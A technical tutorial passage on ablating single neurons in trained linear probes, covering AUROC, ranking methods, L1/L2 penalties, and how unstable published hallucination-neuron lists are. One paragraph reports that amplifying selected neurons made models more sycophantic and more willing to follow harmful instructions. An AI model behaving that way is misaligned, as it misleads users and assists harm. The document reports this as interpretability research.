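# Ablating Single Neurons in a Trained Probe: What Accuracy Drops Show About Individual Importance and Joint Use

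## What a probe is and what removing one of its neurons tests

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. For example, a probe might use a language model's activity to predict whether a person or a machine wrote a text. If it predicts well on texts it was not trained on, that information can be read from the model's activity. Ablating a single neuron means removing one of the many numbers the probe receives and measuring how much worse it predicts. The result is easy to misread because a probe can draw on hundreds of neurons at once, many of which carry overlapping information.

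### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, that depend on the input. BERT-base, an older language model still used in much of this research, has 12 layers, and each layer outputs 768 numbers for every piece of text. Researchers get a single list for a whole text by either averaging over its pieces or taking the activations at a special marker at the start. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) joins the marker's activations from all 12 layers into one vector of 9,216 numbers.

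They call each of those numbers a neuron and warn that the word has two meanings. In work on probing language models, a neuron is any single coordinate of a network's activations. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) use the word this way in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*. By this definition, the output of a BERT layer has 768 neurons, and that of an attention head (a smaller component inside the layer) has 64. Other researchers use the word only for units in a network's feed-forward layers, taken just after the nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. BERT-base has 3,072 of those per layer.

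The narrow usage rests on a symmetry argument. If later layers only multiply a set of activations by a matrix, one could rotate the activation space and rotate the matrix back to compensate, and the network would compute exactly the same thing. The original axes are therefore not special, and there is little reason to expect any one of them to represent something on its own. A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. For this reason, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) study only feed-forward units in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*.

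The broad meaning of "neuron" is the natural one for a probe, because each coordinate the probe reads has its own weight and can be removed whether or not it means anything by itself.

### The probe and its score

Let $x_1, \dots, x_d$ be the neurons' values on one example. A linear probe multiplies each value by a weight, adds the products, and adds a constant $b$, the intercept:

$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

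The probe predicts the positive class when the score $s$ is above 0. Logistic regression also converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is above one half exactly when $s$ is above 0. For example, if a probe has two neurons with weights 2 and −0.5 and an intercept of −1, then an input with neuron values 0.9 and 0.4 has a score of −1 + 1.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the probe predicts the positive class.

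Training sets the probe's weights and intercept without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which must not alter what they measure. Their probes had a set of weights and an intercept for each of many classes. With two classes, the difference between the class scores gives the single score above.

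### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples the probe classifies correctly, which depends on whether each score falls above or below 0. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It depends only on the order of the scores. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) defines it as the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 if every positive example scores above every negative one, and 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the label.

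Here are six scored examples, along with the same scores after adding 3 to each.

| Example | True label | Score | Score + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| B | positive | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| C | positive | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| D | negative | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| E | negative | −1.1 | 1.9 |
| F | negative | −1.9 | 1.1 |

With the original scores, the probe gets C and D wrong, so its accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, and here there are nine pairs. A and B score higher than all three negatives, while C scores higher than E and F but lower than D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

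After the shift, every score is above 0, so the probe classifies every example as positive and its accuracy falls to 50%. The nine comparisons don't change, because $s + c$ exceeds $t + c$ exactly when $s$ exceeds $t$, so AUROC is still 0.89. A different shift can raise accuracy. Adding 0.4 instead moves C to 0.1, which corrects that error and brings accuracy to 5/6. No shift reaches 100%, because C scores below D.

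*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves, pair by pair, that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores also leaves AUROC unchanged. Ranking examples by score therefore gives the same AUROC as ranking them by probability. A transformation that maps different scores to the same value can change AUROC, because it creates ties.

Researchers often treat the ordering of scores and the choice of threshold as separate problems. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors in a language model's reasoning, uses AUROC to pick the best layer and sets the decision threshold afterwards. Moving a threshold from 0 to $\tau$ has the same effect as subtracting $\tau$ from every score, so setting the threshold amounts to choosing a new intercept. Ablation can also shift the scores, but as a side effect that nobody chooses.

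### Three operations called ablation

Papers use "ablation" for at least three procedures. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists "feature ablation" as a method that trains a new model without the feature. In *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), "zero-ablation" means deleting a direction from a network's activations while the network runs. A third procedure alters the inputs of a probe that has already finished training.

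That last procedure is ablation with a frozen probe. The researcher keeps the trained weights and intercept, overwrites neuron $i$ with a fixed value on every test example (usually 0, or the neuron's average over the training data), and recomputes the scores. The researcher does not rerun the network, so in Blicharz and Grunwald's 9,216-number vector, overwriting a neuron from layer 2 leaves the numbers from layers 3 to 12 unchanged, even though those layers build on layer 2's output in the network. The change in performance shows how much this particular trained probe depends on neuron $i$.

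To refit, the researcher also drops neuron $i$ from the training data and trains a new probe on the remaining neurons. The new probe can put more weight on other neurons that carry the same information, so the result shows whether the label is still linearly readable without neuron $i$. It is a poor guide to what the old probe relied on because, as Covert and colleagues point out, the predictions of separately trained models do not come from the original model.

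To ablate inside the running network, the researcher changes the neuron during the computation, lets the later layers work with the changed value, and measures the network's own output, such as the quality of a translation. Any probe has done its work once it has helped to choose the neuron. Jiang's version removes a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1 from the activation vector $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

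If $\hat{w}$ points along a single axis, the formula sets one neuron to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is evidence about the network's behaviour. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) distinguish information that neurons encode from information that the model uses. Refitting a probe gives evidence about what is encoded, while intervening in the network gives evidence about what is used.

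Jiang gives a small example in which the three differ. The label $y$ is 0 or 1, and half the examples are positive. The network stores the label twice, so $h = (y, y)$. Suppose the probe uses only the first copy, $x_1$, with $s = -0.5 + x_1$. We then set $x_1$ to 0.

- The frozen probe scores every example at −0.5 and calls everything negative. Its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.
- A refitted probe reads the second copy instead and stays at 100%.
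- The network's performance collapses if its later layers read the first copy, and does not change if they read the second.

All three results are correct, but readers can't tell which one a report contains if its only description of the method is "we ablated the neuron."

### Removing one neuron and keeping one neuron

Given a way of removing neurons, there are two obvious tests of a single one: remove it and keep everything else, or keep it and remove everything else. Covert and colleagues write both in terms of a function $u(S)$, which here is the probe's performance when only the neurons in the set $S$ remain. Let $D$ be the set of all neurons. The marginal importance of neuron $i$ is the performance lost when that neuron alone goes:

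$$u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

A neuron's standalone performance is $u(\{i\})$, the probe's performance with only that neuron. Covert and colleagues subtract $u(\varnothing)$, the performance with no neurons, which is the right baseline. A frozen probe with every neuron set to 0 gives each example the same score, $b$. All pairs tie, so AUROC is 0.5, and accuracy equals the share of examples in the class selected by the sign of $b$. On a test set that is 90% positive, 90% accuracy from one neuron may therefore be no better than the accuracy with no neurons.

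Both quantities depend on the performance measure and the kind of removal, as well as on the neuron. In the example of the stored copies, the first neuron's marginal importance is 50 percentage points when the probe is frozen and zero when it is refitted.

Joint use is the probe's reliance on several neurons together. It is the reason the two tests can disagree, and toy cases show how. Keep the two copies of $y$, but let the probe use both:

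$$s = -0.5 + 0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2$$

Setting either neuron to 0 still leaves positive examples with a score of 0.1, so accuracy stays at 100% and each neuron has a marginal importance of zero. Setting both to 0 lowers accuracy to 50%. The two neurons are therefore redundant with each other. The keep-one test does detect them, since keeping either one alone gives 100% accuracy.

Removing a neuron can also lower accuracy when that neuron alone carries no information about the label. Let $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $n$ is a disturbance independent of the label and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probe $s = -0.5 + x_1 - x_2$ subtracts the disturbance and is always right. Using $x_2$ alone gives 50% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5, but removing it lowers accuracy by 25 points because the probe then classifies negative examples with $n = 1$ as positive.

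It would be convenient if one test always caught what the other missed. It doesn't. Give the probe two copies of each of those neurons, halve the weights, and set the intercept to −0.6:

$$s = -0.6 + 0.5(x_1 + x_1') - 0.5(x_2 + x_2')$$

Removing one copy of $x_2$ now leaves accuracy unchanged, and keeping only that copy gives chance accuracy, so the neuron appears unused in both tests. However, removing both copies lowers accuracy to 75%.

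Finding such cases means testing sets of neurons. A BERT layer's 768 neurons form 294,528 pairs and $2^{768}$ subsets in all. Testing the neurons one by one takes only 768 evaluations, which is a better reason to start with single neurons than any belief that they act alone.

### Where the practice came from

Ablating a neuron follows the logic of a lesion study in neuroscience, where researchers examine what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe ablation as silencing neurons and measuring the effect on output, and note that technical limits make this hard to do to single neurons in living tissue. In an artificial network, however, an experimenter can record and overwrite every unit. Morcos and other colleagues had already deleted units from image-recognition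 networks and tracked the classification accuracy.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) links probing to neuroscience, where researchers apply linear classifiers to brain scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment. The parallel is fair, but probing may not have come from neuroscience, since Alain and Bengio say they started from a question about how information passes from layer to layer.

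In 2018, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues brought probing and ablation together in language models. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, they ranked neurons by the size of their weights in a trained probe and used ablation to check the ranking. Sajjad and colleagues describe an evaluation that has since become common, in which researchers ablate neurons in order of rank and expect removing the top ones to reduce performance more than removing randomly chosen ones.

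## Training the probe and choosing which neurons to test

Researchers must rank the neurons before they can ablate them in order. Which neurons rank highest can depend on how the researchers divide the data, scale the activations, penalise the probe's weights and score each neuron.

### Separate examples for fitting, ranking and testing

The safest approach is to fit the probe on one set of examples, rank the neurons and choose settings such as the penalty strength on a second, and measure the accuracy drops on a third. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), split their data 70/15/15 into training, development and test sets. They also drew as many negative examples as positive ones and dropped any label with fewer than 200 examples.

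A researcher needs separate examples for ranking neurons and for testing them, because the highest-scoring of many uninformative neurons will look informative by chance. Suppose none of a layer's 768 neurons carries any information about the label, and a researcher computes each one's AUROC on 50 positive and 50 negative examples. A typical neuron will score within about 0.06 of 0.5. If the neurons vary independently, the highest will score near 0.69. On new examples that neuron will score about 0.5, but a researcher who ranks and tests on the same 100 examples won't see the drop.

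### Why raw weights mislead

Neurons differ in scale. Some range over tens of units and others over fractions of one, and a probe needs a large weight to make any use of a neuron with small values. Standardising removes the difference. The researcher subtracts the neuron's mean over the fitting data, $m_i$, and divides by its standard deviation, $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Since $w_i x_i = (w_i \sigma_i)\, z_i + w_i m_i$, a weight of $w_i$ on the raw neuron is equivalent to a weight of $w_i\sigma_i$ on the standardised one, with the constant $w_i m_i$ added to the intercept.

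Take a probe with two neurons and equally many positive and negative examples. Neuron 1 is 20 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one. Neuron 2 is either 0.2 or 0, and it matches the label three times out of four. The probe is

$$s = -1.2 + 0.1x_1 + 2x_2$$

Positive examples score 0.8 or 1.2 and negative examples score −1.2 or −0.8, so accuracy is 100%. Neuron 2 has 20 times the weight of neuron 1, yet setting it to 0 changes no prediction. Setting neuron 1 to 0 makes every score negative and lowers accuracy to 50%.

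The table gives four common ranking scores for the two neurons. The last column shows neuron 1 after dividing its values by 1,000 and multiplying its weight by 1,000, which doesn't change the probe's output.

| Ranking score | Formula | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | $\lvert w_i\rvert$ | 0.1 | 2 | 100 |
| Weight times standard deviation | $\lvert w_i\rvert\,\sigma_i$ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
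| Difference of class means | $\lvert\mu_i^{+}-\mu_i^{-}\rvert$ | 20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Single-neuron AUROC | AUROC of $x_i$ alone | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Absolute weight ranks the neurons wrongly before the rescaling and correctly after it, while the difference of class means ranks them correctly before and wrongly after, so neither score is reliable on raw activations. The other two scores don't depend on units. On standardised inputs, absolute weight and weight times standard deviation are equal, and the difference of means is measured in standard deviations.

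Standardising has to come before fitting because the penalties described next act on the weights. After the rescaling, neuron 1 needs a weight of 100 to have the effect that a weight of 0.1 had before, and a penalised probe might drop a perfect predictor just because of its units.

### L1 and L2 penalties

With hundreds of neurons and limited data, a logistic regression can fit accidents of its training examples. Researchers therefore add a penalty on the size of the weights to the quantity that training minimises. The two usual penalties are

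$$\text{L1: } \lambda\sum_i |w_i| \qquad\qquad \text{L2: } \lambda\sum_i w_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Many programs ask for $C = 1/\lambda$ instead, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty.

An L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly 0. Moving a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds $0.01\lambda$ to the loss, so the weight stays at 0 unless the move improves the fit by more than that. Under L2, the same move adds only $0.0001\lambda$, which almost any improvement in fit outweighs. An L2 probe therefore tends to keep a small nonzero weight on nearly every neuron.

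The penalties also affect correlated neurons differently. Suppose two neurons are exact copies and their weights must sum to 1. The L2 penalty is $\lambda$ if one copy has all the weight and $0.5\lambda$ if they share it equally, so training with L2 splits the weight equally. The L1 penalty is $\lambda$ for every split between the copies. If the neurons are near-copies, small chance variations in the sample can determine which one an L1 probe keeps.

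That accident then affects the ablation results, even when the activations are identical. In the earlier example of a label stored twice, an L1 penalty pushes training towards the probe that reads one copy, which loses 50 points of accuracy when that copy is ablated. An L2 penalty pushes training towards the probe that reads both copies, which loses no accuracy when either one is ablated.

In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues combined both penalties in a method called the elastic net to get a short list without discarding whole groups of correlated neurons. With any penalty, the list also depends on how strong the penalty is and how much data is used. In their study of AI-text detection, Blicharz and Grunwald found that L1 selections agreed more between runs as the number of examples grew. They also found that very strong penalties could give perfect agreement, but only because every run selected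 nothing.

### What each ranking favours

Weights come from fitting all the neurons together, so they reflect what a neuron adds to the others. Class means and single-neuron AUROC look at one neuron at a time and need no multi-neuron probe. (An AUROC well below 0.5 is as informative as one well above it, so the ranking should use the distance from 0.5.)

Scoring neurons one at a time misses those that help only in combination with others. In the earlier example with $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$, the second neuron has the same mean in both classes and an AUROC of 0.5, so it ranks last on both scores. Yet removing it lowers the probe's accuracy by 25 points, and its weight of −1 is as large in magnitude as the other neuron's.

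Ranking neurons by probe weight and ranking them by class means go wrong in opposite ways when several neurons carry the same signal. If ten neurons carry the same strong signal and an L2-regularized probe gives each a weight of 0.1, all ten rank below a neuron with a weaker signal and a weight of 0.3. Ranking by class means puts all ten at the top, even though nine of them add no new information.

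Ranking neurons by weight times standard deviation matches the ablation most closely. Replacing a neuron by its mean changes the score by $w_i(m_i - x_i)$, and the standard deviation of that change is exactly $|w_i|\sigma_i$. This measures how much the score changes, but whether any prediction flips also depends on how near the examples lie to the decision boundary. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) includes a similar ranking based on SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by a rule from game theory. For a linear probe's score, each SHAP value is the weight times the neuron's distance from its mean, and the ranking averages the absolute values. The same work also trains a separate one-neuron probe for every neuron and picks the neuron whose probe has the highest likelihood, which is similar to ranking by single-neuron AUROC but takes more compute.

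It is hard to predict from such toy cases which ranking will do best in practice. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared ranking neurons by L1 weight with ranking them by difference of means. L1 weight worked better for very short lists, but difference of means generally overtook it somewhere between 5 and 10 neurons. If redundancy were the only factor, we would expect the opposite, because a longer list ranked by difference of means has more room for neurons that carry the same information.

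The ranking may not mean much past the first few places. When Gurnee and colleagues trained one-neuron probes to detect compound words, one to five neurons usually stood out, but the top 50 all had high F1 scores (a measure that combines false alarms and misses). So a neuron ranked 12th on one sample could easily rank 30th on another.

### A good probe can make a bad ranking look good

Researchers commonly checked a ranking by training a probe on its top $k$ neurons and reporting the accuracy. In 2021 Antverg and Belinkov objected that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking. A strong classifier may do well even with badly chosen neurons, and a weak one may do poorly even with well-chosen ones.

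They tested the objection by swapping rankings between classifiers. One ranking came from the weights of a linear probe. Another came from a Gaussian classifier, which assumes bell-shaped activations and repeatedly adds the neuron that helps it most. A third, called Probeless, used the difference between class means and required no classifier. They took each ranking forwards and backwards, added a random order, and tested all seven orders with both classifiers. The tasks were to predict grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, in nine languages from three layers of multilingual BERT, for 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

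In almost half of the 156 cases, the forward rankings beat the random one, and the random one beat the reversed ones. In the rest, one classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking did better than the other classifier with its own best ranking. Sometimes the better classifier was the Gaussian one, which tended to memorise each word's label. Antverg and Belinkov could tell because the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on a control task with random labels was smaller. In other cases, the activations did not follow a bell curve, and the Gaussian classifier was less accurate than always guessing the most common class.

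To compare rankings fairly, the classifier must stay the same. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own on small sets of neurons, but better with its own on large sets. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

The Probeless ranking did better, however, when Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons inside the network. They shifted top-ranked neurons from the mean of one class towards the mean of another and checked whether the model now predicted the same word with a different grammatical form. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons produced this change in 37% of predictions, while setting the same neurons to 0 produced it in none. So the ranking that works best for a probe does not necessarily pick the neurons that the network uses most.

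Fan and colleagues compared six ranking methods in 2023. For part-of-speech labels in BERT, a new classifier trained on the top 30 neurons reached 95% accuracy with an L2 ranking, 93% with L1 and 92% with Probeless. Classifiers trained on random neurons reached 81% with 30 neurons and 92% with 100, the same as with Probeless's top 30. Accuracy after refitting is clearly a crude measure of how good a ranking is.

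Fan and colleagues proposed scoring each method by its agreement with the others, reasoning that neurons found by several methods are more likely to matter. Probeless agreed most with the rest, and the Gaussian ranking agreed least. They report that the best methods share over 60% of their top neurons. That figure describes particular pairs, with Probeless and the elastic net overlapping by up to 66%, and L1 and the elastic net by up to 64%. L2 overlapped with no other method by more than 29%. As the researchers acknowledge, methods that make the same mistake will also agree with each other, so consensus can't establish that a ranking is right. The low overlap for L2 matters more here, because it means that changing only the penalty on a linear probe replaces most of the top neurons.

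### High weight and large accuracy drop

A more direct check is to test whether removing the neurons with the largest weights lowers accuracy the most. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this for image classifiers. They state explicitly that by "neuron" they mean a single weight, which is one connection in the network. They ranked all the weights by absolute size, set weights to 0 one at a time, ranked them again by the accuracy lost, and compared the two rankings.

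On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the largest 10% of weights overlapped by slightly more than 25% with the 10% whose removal reduced accuracy most. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 10%, so size is somewhat informative, but most of the largest weights were not in the second group.

Disturbing the whole top tenth at once did far more harm. In ResNet-18, an image network, adding a constant to those weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. When Chen and colleagues instead removed weights and retrained the network, the damage that retraining could not repair was concentrated in a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

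The overlap figure may understate how well size predicts a weight's importance. Removing one weight from a large network barely changes accuracy, so the ranking by accuracy lost is partly noise, which would lower the overlap. The researchers give no estimates of variance.

The result applies to probes better than the odd definition of "neuron" suggests. In a linear probe with one score, each neuron has one weight, and setting the neuron to 0 has the same effect as setting its weight to 0. But a probe has no later layers to compensate for the change or amplify it, so a mismatch between a neuron's weight and the accuracy drop must come from the scale of the neurons, their correlations, or the position of the examples relative to the boundary.

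### The hallucination neurons

The best-documented case of an unstable list concerns neurons that predict hallucinations, the plausible but false answers that language models sometimes give. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones. They scored each feed-forward neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it adds to its layer's output, divided by the length of the whole output. They trained an L1 probe on these scores and kept the neurons with positive weights. They also used the text around the answers as negative examples, so that the probe would not select neurons that are active on any text.

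The lists were very short. The one for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, held about 35 neurons, or 0.10 per thousand. A classifier on those neurons detected hallucinations on the trivia set with 76.9% accuracy, against 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. Across six models and four sets of questions, the selected neurons did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the selected neurons reached 43.1% and the random ones 50.6%. Gao and colleagues also scaled up the selected neurons inside the models, which generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, agree with mistaken users and follow harmful instructions.

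Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy and the language model's trivia score with the selected neurons suppressed. This selects for lists of neurons whose suppression does little harm to the trivia score, so finding little harm there can't count as a separate discovery about the neurons.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same family, using three question sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web questions). The probes still detected hallucinations, with AUROCs on Gemma of 0.811 for TriviaQA, 0.974 for BioASQ and 0.628 for NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say that the TriviaQA and BioASQ results exceed the original ones, but they compare the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5 with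 the original's accuracy gain over random neurons, which is a different quantity.

With stricter labels and a fixed penalty, the probe for TriviaQA selected 9 neurons in Gemma, about a quarter of the original number. Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics and set a cut-off for concern on four of them.

Two of the diagnostics measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten neurons that share six have an index of 6/14, or 0.43. The table shows the three diagnostics that examine one question set at a time. The TriviaQA column comes from a second run, which selected 10 neurons.

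| Diagnostic on Gemma 3 4B | Cause for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean Jaccard index between lists from resampled training data | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the L1 list among equally many top L2 neurons | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

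Every entry is on the worrying side of its cut-off. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had at least one close partner that the probe left out. This does not show that L1 tends to select correlated neurons, because neurons chosen at random might have close partners too. But one good substitute is enough to show that a neuron is not unique. Cavus and colleagues describe the cut-offs as rules of thumb, and the L2 comparison is strict because it requires a match among the top 4 to 10 of 348,160 neurons. Even so, a list that loses most of its neurons under a different penalty is a poor basis for claims about particular ones.

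The fourth diagnostic compares suppressing the selected neurons inside the model with suppressing random neurons from the same layers. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%, more than half of an already small drop. In MedGemma on BioASQ, accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.7% with the selected neurons suppressed, but rose to 50.4% with random ones suppressed. Cavus and colleagues call both effects statistically significant and say that random neurons do not reproduce them, but their test compares suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model untouched, not with suppressing random neurons.

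Their last diagnostic compares neuron lists across question sets and models. The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists for Gemma shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, while the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. Yet the probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so two lists with no neurons in common can evidently carry much of the same signal.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found similar instability with five other models. They retrained each L1 probe with five random seeds, and the resulting lists of neurons had a mean Jaccard index of 0.467 across 60 experiments. They take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect genuine signal. The overlap does confirm that, but if two lists are equally long, an index of 0.467 means about 36% of each is missing from the other. Their probes transferred much worse than those of Cavus and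 colleagues, with a mean AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Their domains ranged from law to computer code and moral judgement, whereas Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions.

### One list among several

The same activations would therefore support several different lists of top-ranked neurons. This is easy to overlook with an L1 probe because every neuron outside its list has a weight of 0. Ablating one of these neurons with the probe frozen does not change its accuracy, even if the neuron is a near-perfect copy of one on the list. The zero weight results from the fit and does not measure how much information the neuron carries.

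Repeating the selection on resampled data helps to expose the problem. Stability selection, as *RobustModelMaker* (2026) implements it, keeps a feature only if at least 70% of the repeated fits select it. This rule can discard both of two nearly identical neurons. If an L1 probe picks one in half of the fits and the other in the remaining half, neither reaches 70%, although every fit relied on one of them. A simulation in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) also found that resampling gives biased estimates of how often an L1 model would select a variable, so the selection frequencies are not reliable probabilities. Publishing these frequencies along with each neuron's closest correlates is more informative than publishing only the neurons that pass.

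Some neurons appeared on more than one list. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. This makes it the strongest candidate that Cavus and colleagues found, but they did not ablate it on its own.

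## Zeroing the neurons one at a time

Zeroing each neuron of a frozen probe in turn is quick, but the resulting accuracy drop combines two effects. The probe loses whatever information the neuron carried, and all its scores shift if the neuron's average activation was not 0. Attributing the whole drop to lost information can more than double a neuron's apparent importance.

### The procedure

The researcher needs a frozen probe and test examples that played no part in fitting it or ranking its neurons.

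1. Score every test example with the original activations. Record the accuracy, the AUROC and each example's score.
2. Set neuron $i$ to 0 on every test example.
3. Rescore the examples with the same weights and intercept, and subtract the new accuracy from the baseline.
4. Restore the neuron's original values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the next neuron.

If the researcher forgets step 4, the second neuron's accuracy drop will include the effect of zeroing the first, and the test will measure growing groups of neurons instead of single ones. Dalvi and colleagues deliberately zeroed whole groups when they checked their neuron rankings in a trained probe, and *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) did the same.

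With a linear probe, step 3 takes one subtraction per example. Setting $x_i$ to 0 removes one term from the weighted sum, so the new score is

$$s' = s - w_i x_i$$

It is worth rescoring all the examples, not just those on which the neuron is most active. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) zeroed every neuron of ResNet-50, an image network, one at a time. On average, the 10% of images that most activated a neuron accounted for only 31% of its effect on the network's performance.

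### A running example

The following probe is small enough to work out by hand. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, with equally many examples of each. The probe reads 16 neurons:

$$x_i = 1 + d_i\,y + n_i$$

Here $n_i$ is random noise that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently for each neuron. The signal strength $d_i$ is 1.2 for neuron 1 and 0.4 for each of the other 15, so there is one strong neuron and 15 weak ones. Every neuron has an average of 1. The probe is

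$$s = -14.4 + 2.4\,x_1 + 0.8\,(x_2 + \dots + x_{16})$$

A logistic regression would reach these weights with unlimited training data, because each neuron changes the log-odds of the positive class by $2d_i(x_i - 1)$.

To find the accuracy, substitute the formula for $x_i$ into the score and collect the terms:

- The constants add up to 2.4 + 15 × 0.8 = 14.4, which cancels the intercept.
- The label contributes 2.4 × 1.2 + 15 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 7.68 times $y$.
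- The noise has variance 2.4² + 15 × 0.8² = 15.36, which is a standard deviation of 3.92.

Positive examples therefore score 7.68 on average and negative ones −7.68, each with a standard deviation of 3.92. The accuracy is $\Phi(7.68/3.92) = \Phi(1.96)$, or 97.5%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's averages 15.36 and has a standard deviation of $3.92\sqrt{2} = 5.54$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2.77) = 0.997$.

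### When a prediction flips

An example's margin, $|s|$, is the distance between its score $s$ and 0. Zeroing neuron $i$ changes the score by $-w_i x_i$. The prediction flips only if this change has the opposite sign to $s$ and is larger in magnitude than the margin.

Suppose neuron 1 has the value 1.5 on three examples. Zeroing it lowers each of their scores by 2.4 × 1.5 = 3.6. An example that scored 5 now scores 1.4, so its prediction stays positive. One that scored 3 now scores −0.6, so its prediction flips to negative. One that scored −3 now scores −6.6, which is further from the boundary.

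The accuracy drop therefore can't exceed the share of test examples whose margin is smaller than $|w_i x_i|$. It may be much smaller, since some changes push scores away from the boundary and some flips correct a wrong prediction. A drop of zero can mean that zeroing the neuron broke as many predictions as it corrected, so it helps to count the two separately.

A confident probe will therefore show small drops even for neurons with large weights. Margins matter only relative to one neuron's contribution, because multiplying all the weights and the intercept by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing which predictions flip. If the running example has 60 weak neurons instead of 15, and the intercept is set to −50.4 to match, accuracy rises to 99.96%. Neuron 1 still has the same signal and weight, but zeroing it now lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 9 points in the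 original probe.

Probes on real language models are often this confident. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tracked probes for 164 concepts through a language model's training. Once training was under way, median accuracy was at least 99.8%, and the median margin was between 13.8 and 16.5. Whether margins of that size protect a prediction depends on how much each neuron contributes to the score, but with accuracy this close to 100%, few examples lie near the boundary.

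Blicharz and Grunwald took human-written texts, overwrote between 53 and 92 selected neurons with values from machine-written texts, and counted how often the frozen probe changed its prediction from human to machine. For texts from Cohere's model, where the probe was least accurate at 90.5%, 8.15% of predictions flipped. For GPT-2, where its accuracy was 95.9%, 3.13% flipped. Fewer than 2% flipped for each of the other four text generators, where its accuracy was above 97%. Accuracy is only a stand-in for the margins here, and the neurons differed between generators, but we would expect this pattern if nearness to the boundary mattered most.

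Other measures can detect changes that don't flip any predictions. Oikarinen and Weng averaged the change in accuracy with the change in loss, which also reflects how much probability the network assigns to the right answer. For a linear probe, we can average the change in the score, counting movement towards the correct side as positive. By this measure, zeroing neuron 1 lowers the score by 2.88 on average, and zeroing a weak neuron lowers it by 0.32. Both figures are the same whether there are 15 weak neurons or 60.

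### Information lost and boundary shifted

The term that zeroing removes has two parts. If $m_i$ is the neuron's mean, then

$$w_i x_i = w_i(x_i - m_i) + w_i m_i$$

Only the first part varies between examples, so only it can help tell the classes apart. The second is the same for every example, so removing it only moves the decision boundary, like changing the intercept. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same split for attention heads. Zeroing a head removes both its mean and its variation, while replacing its output with the mean removes only the variation.

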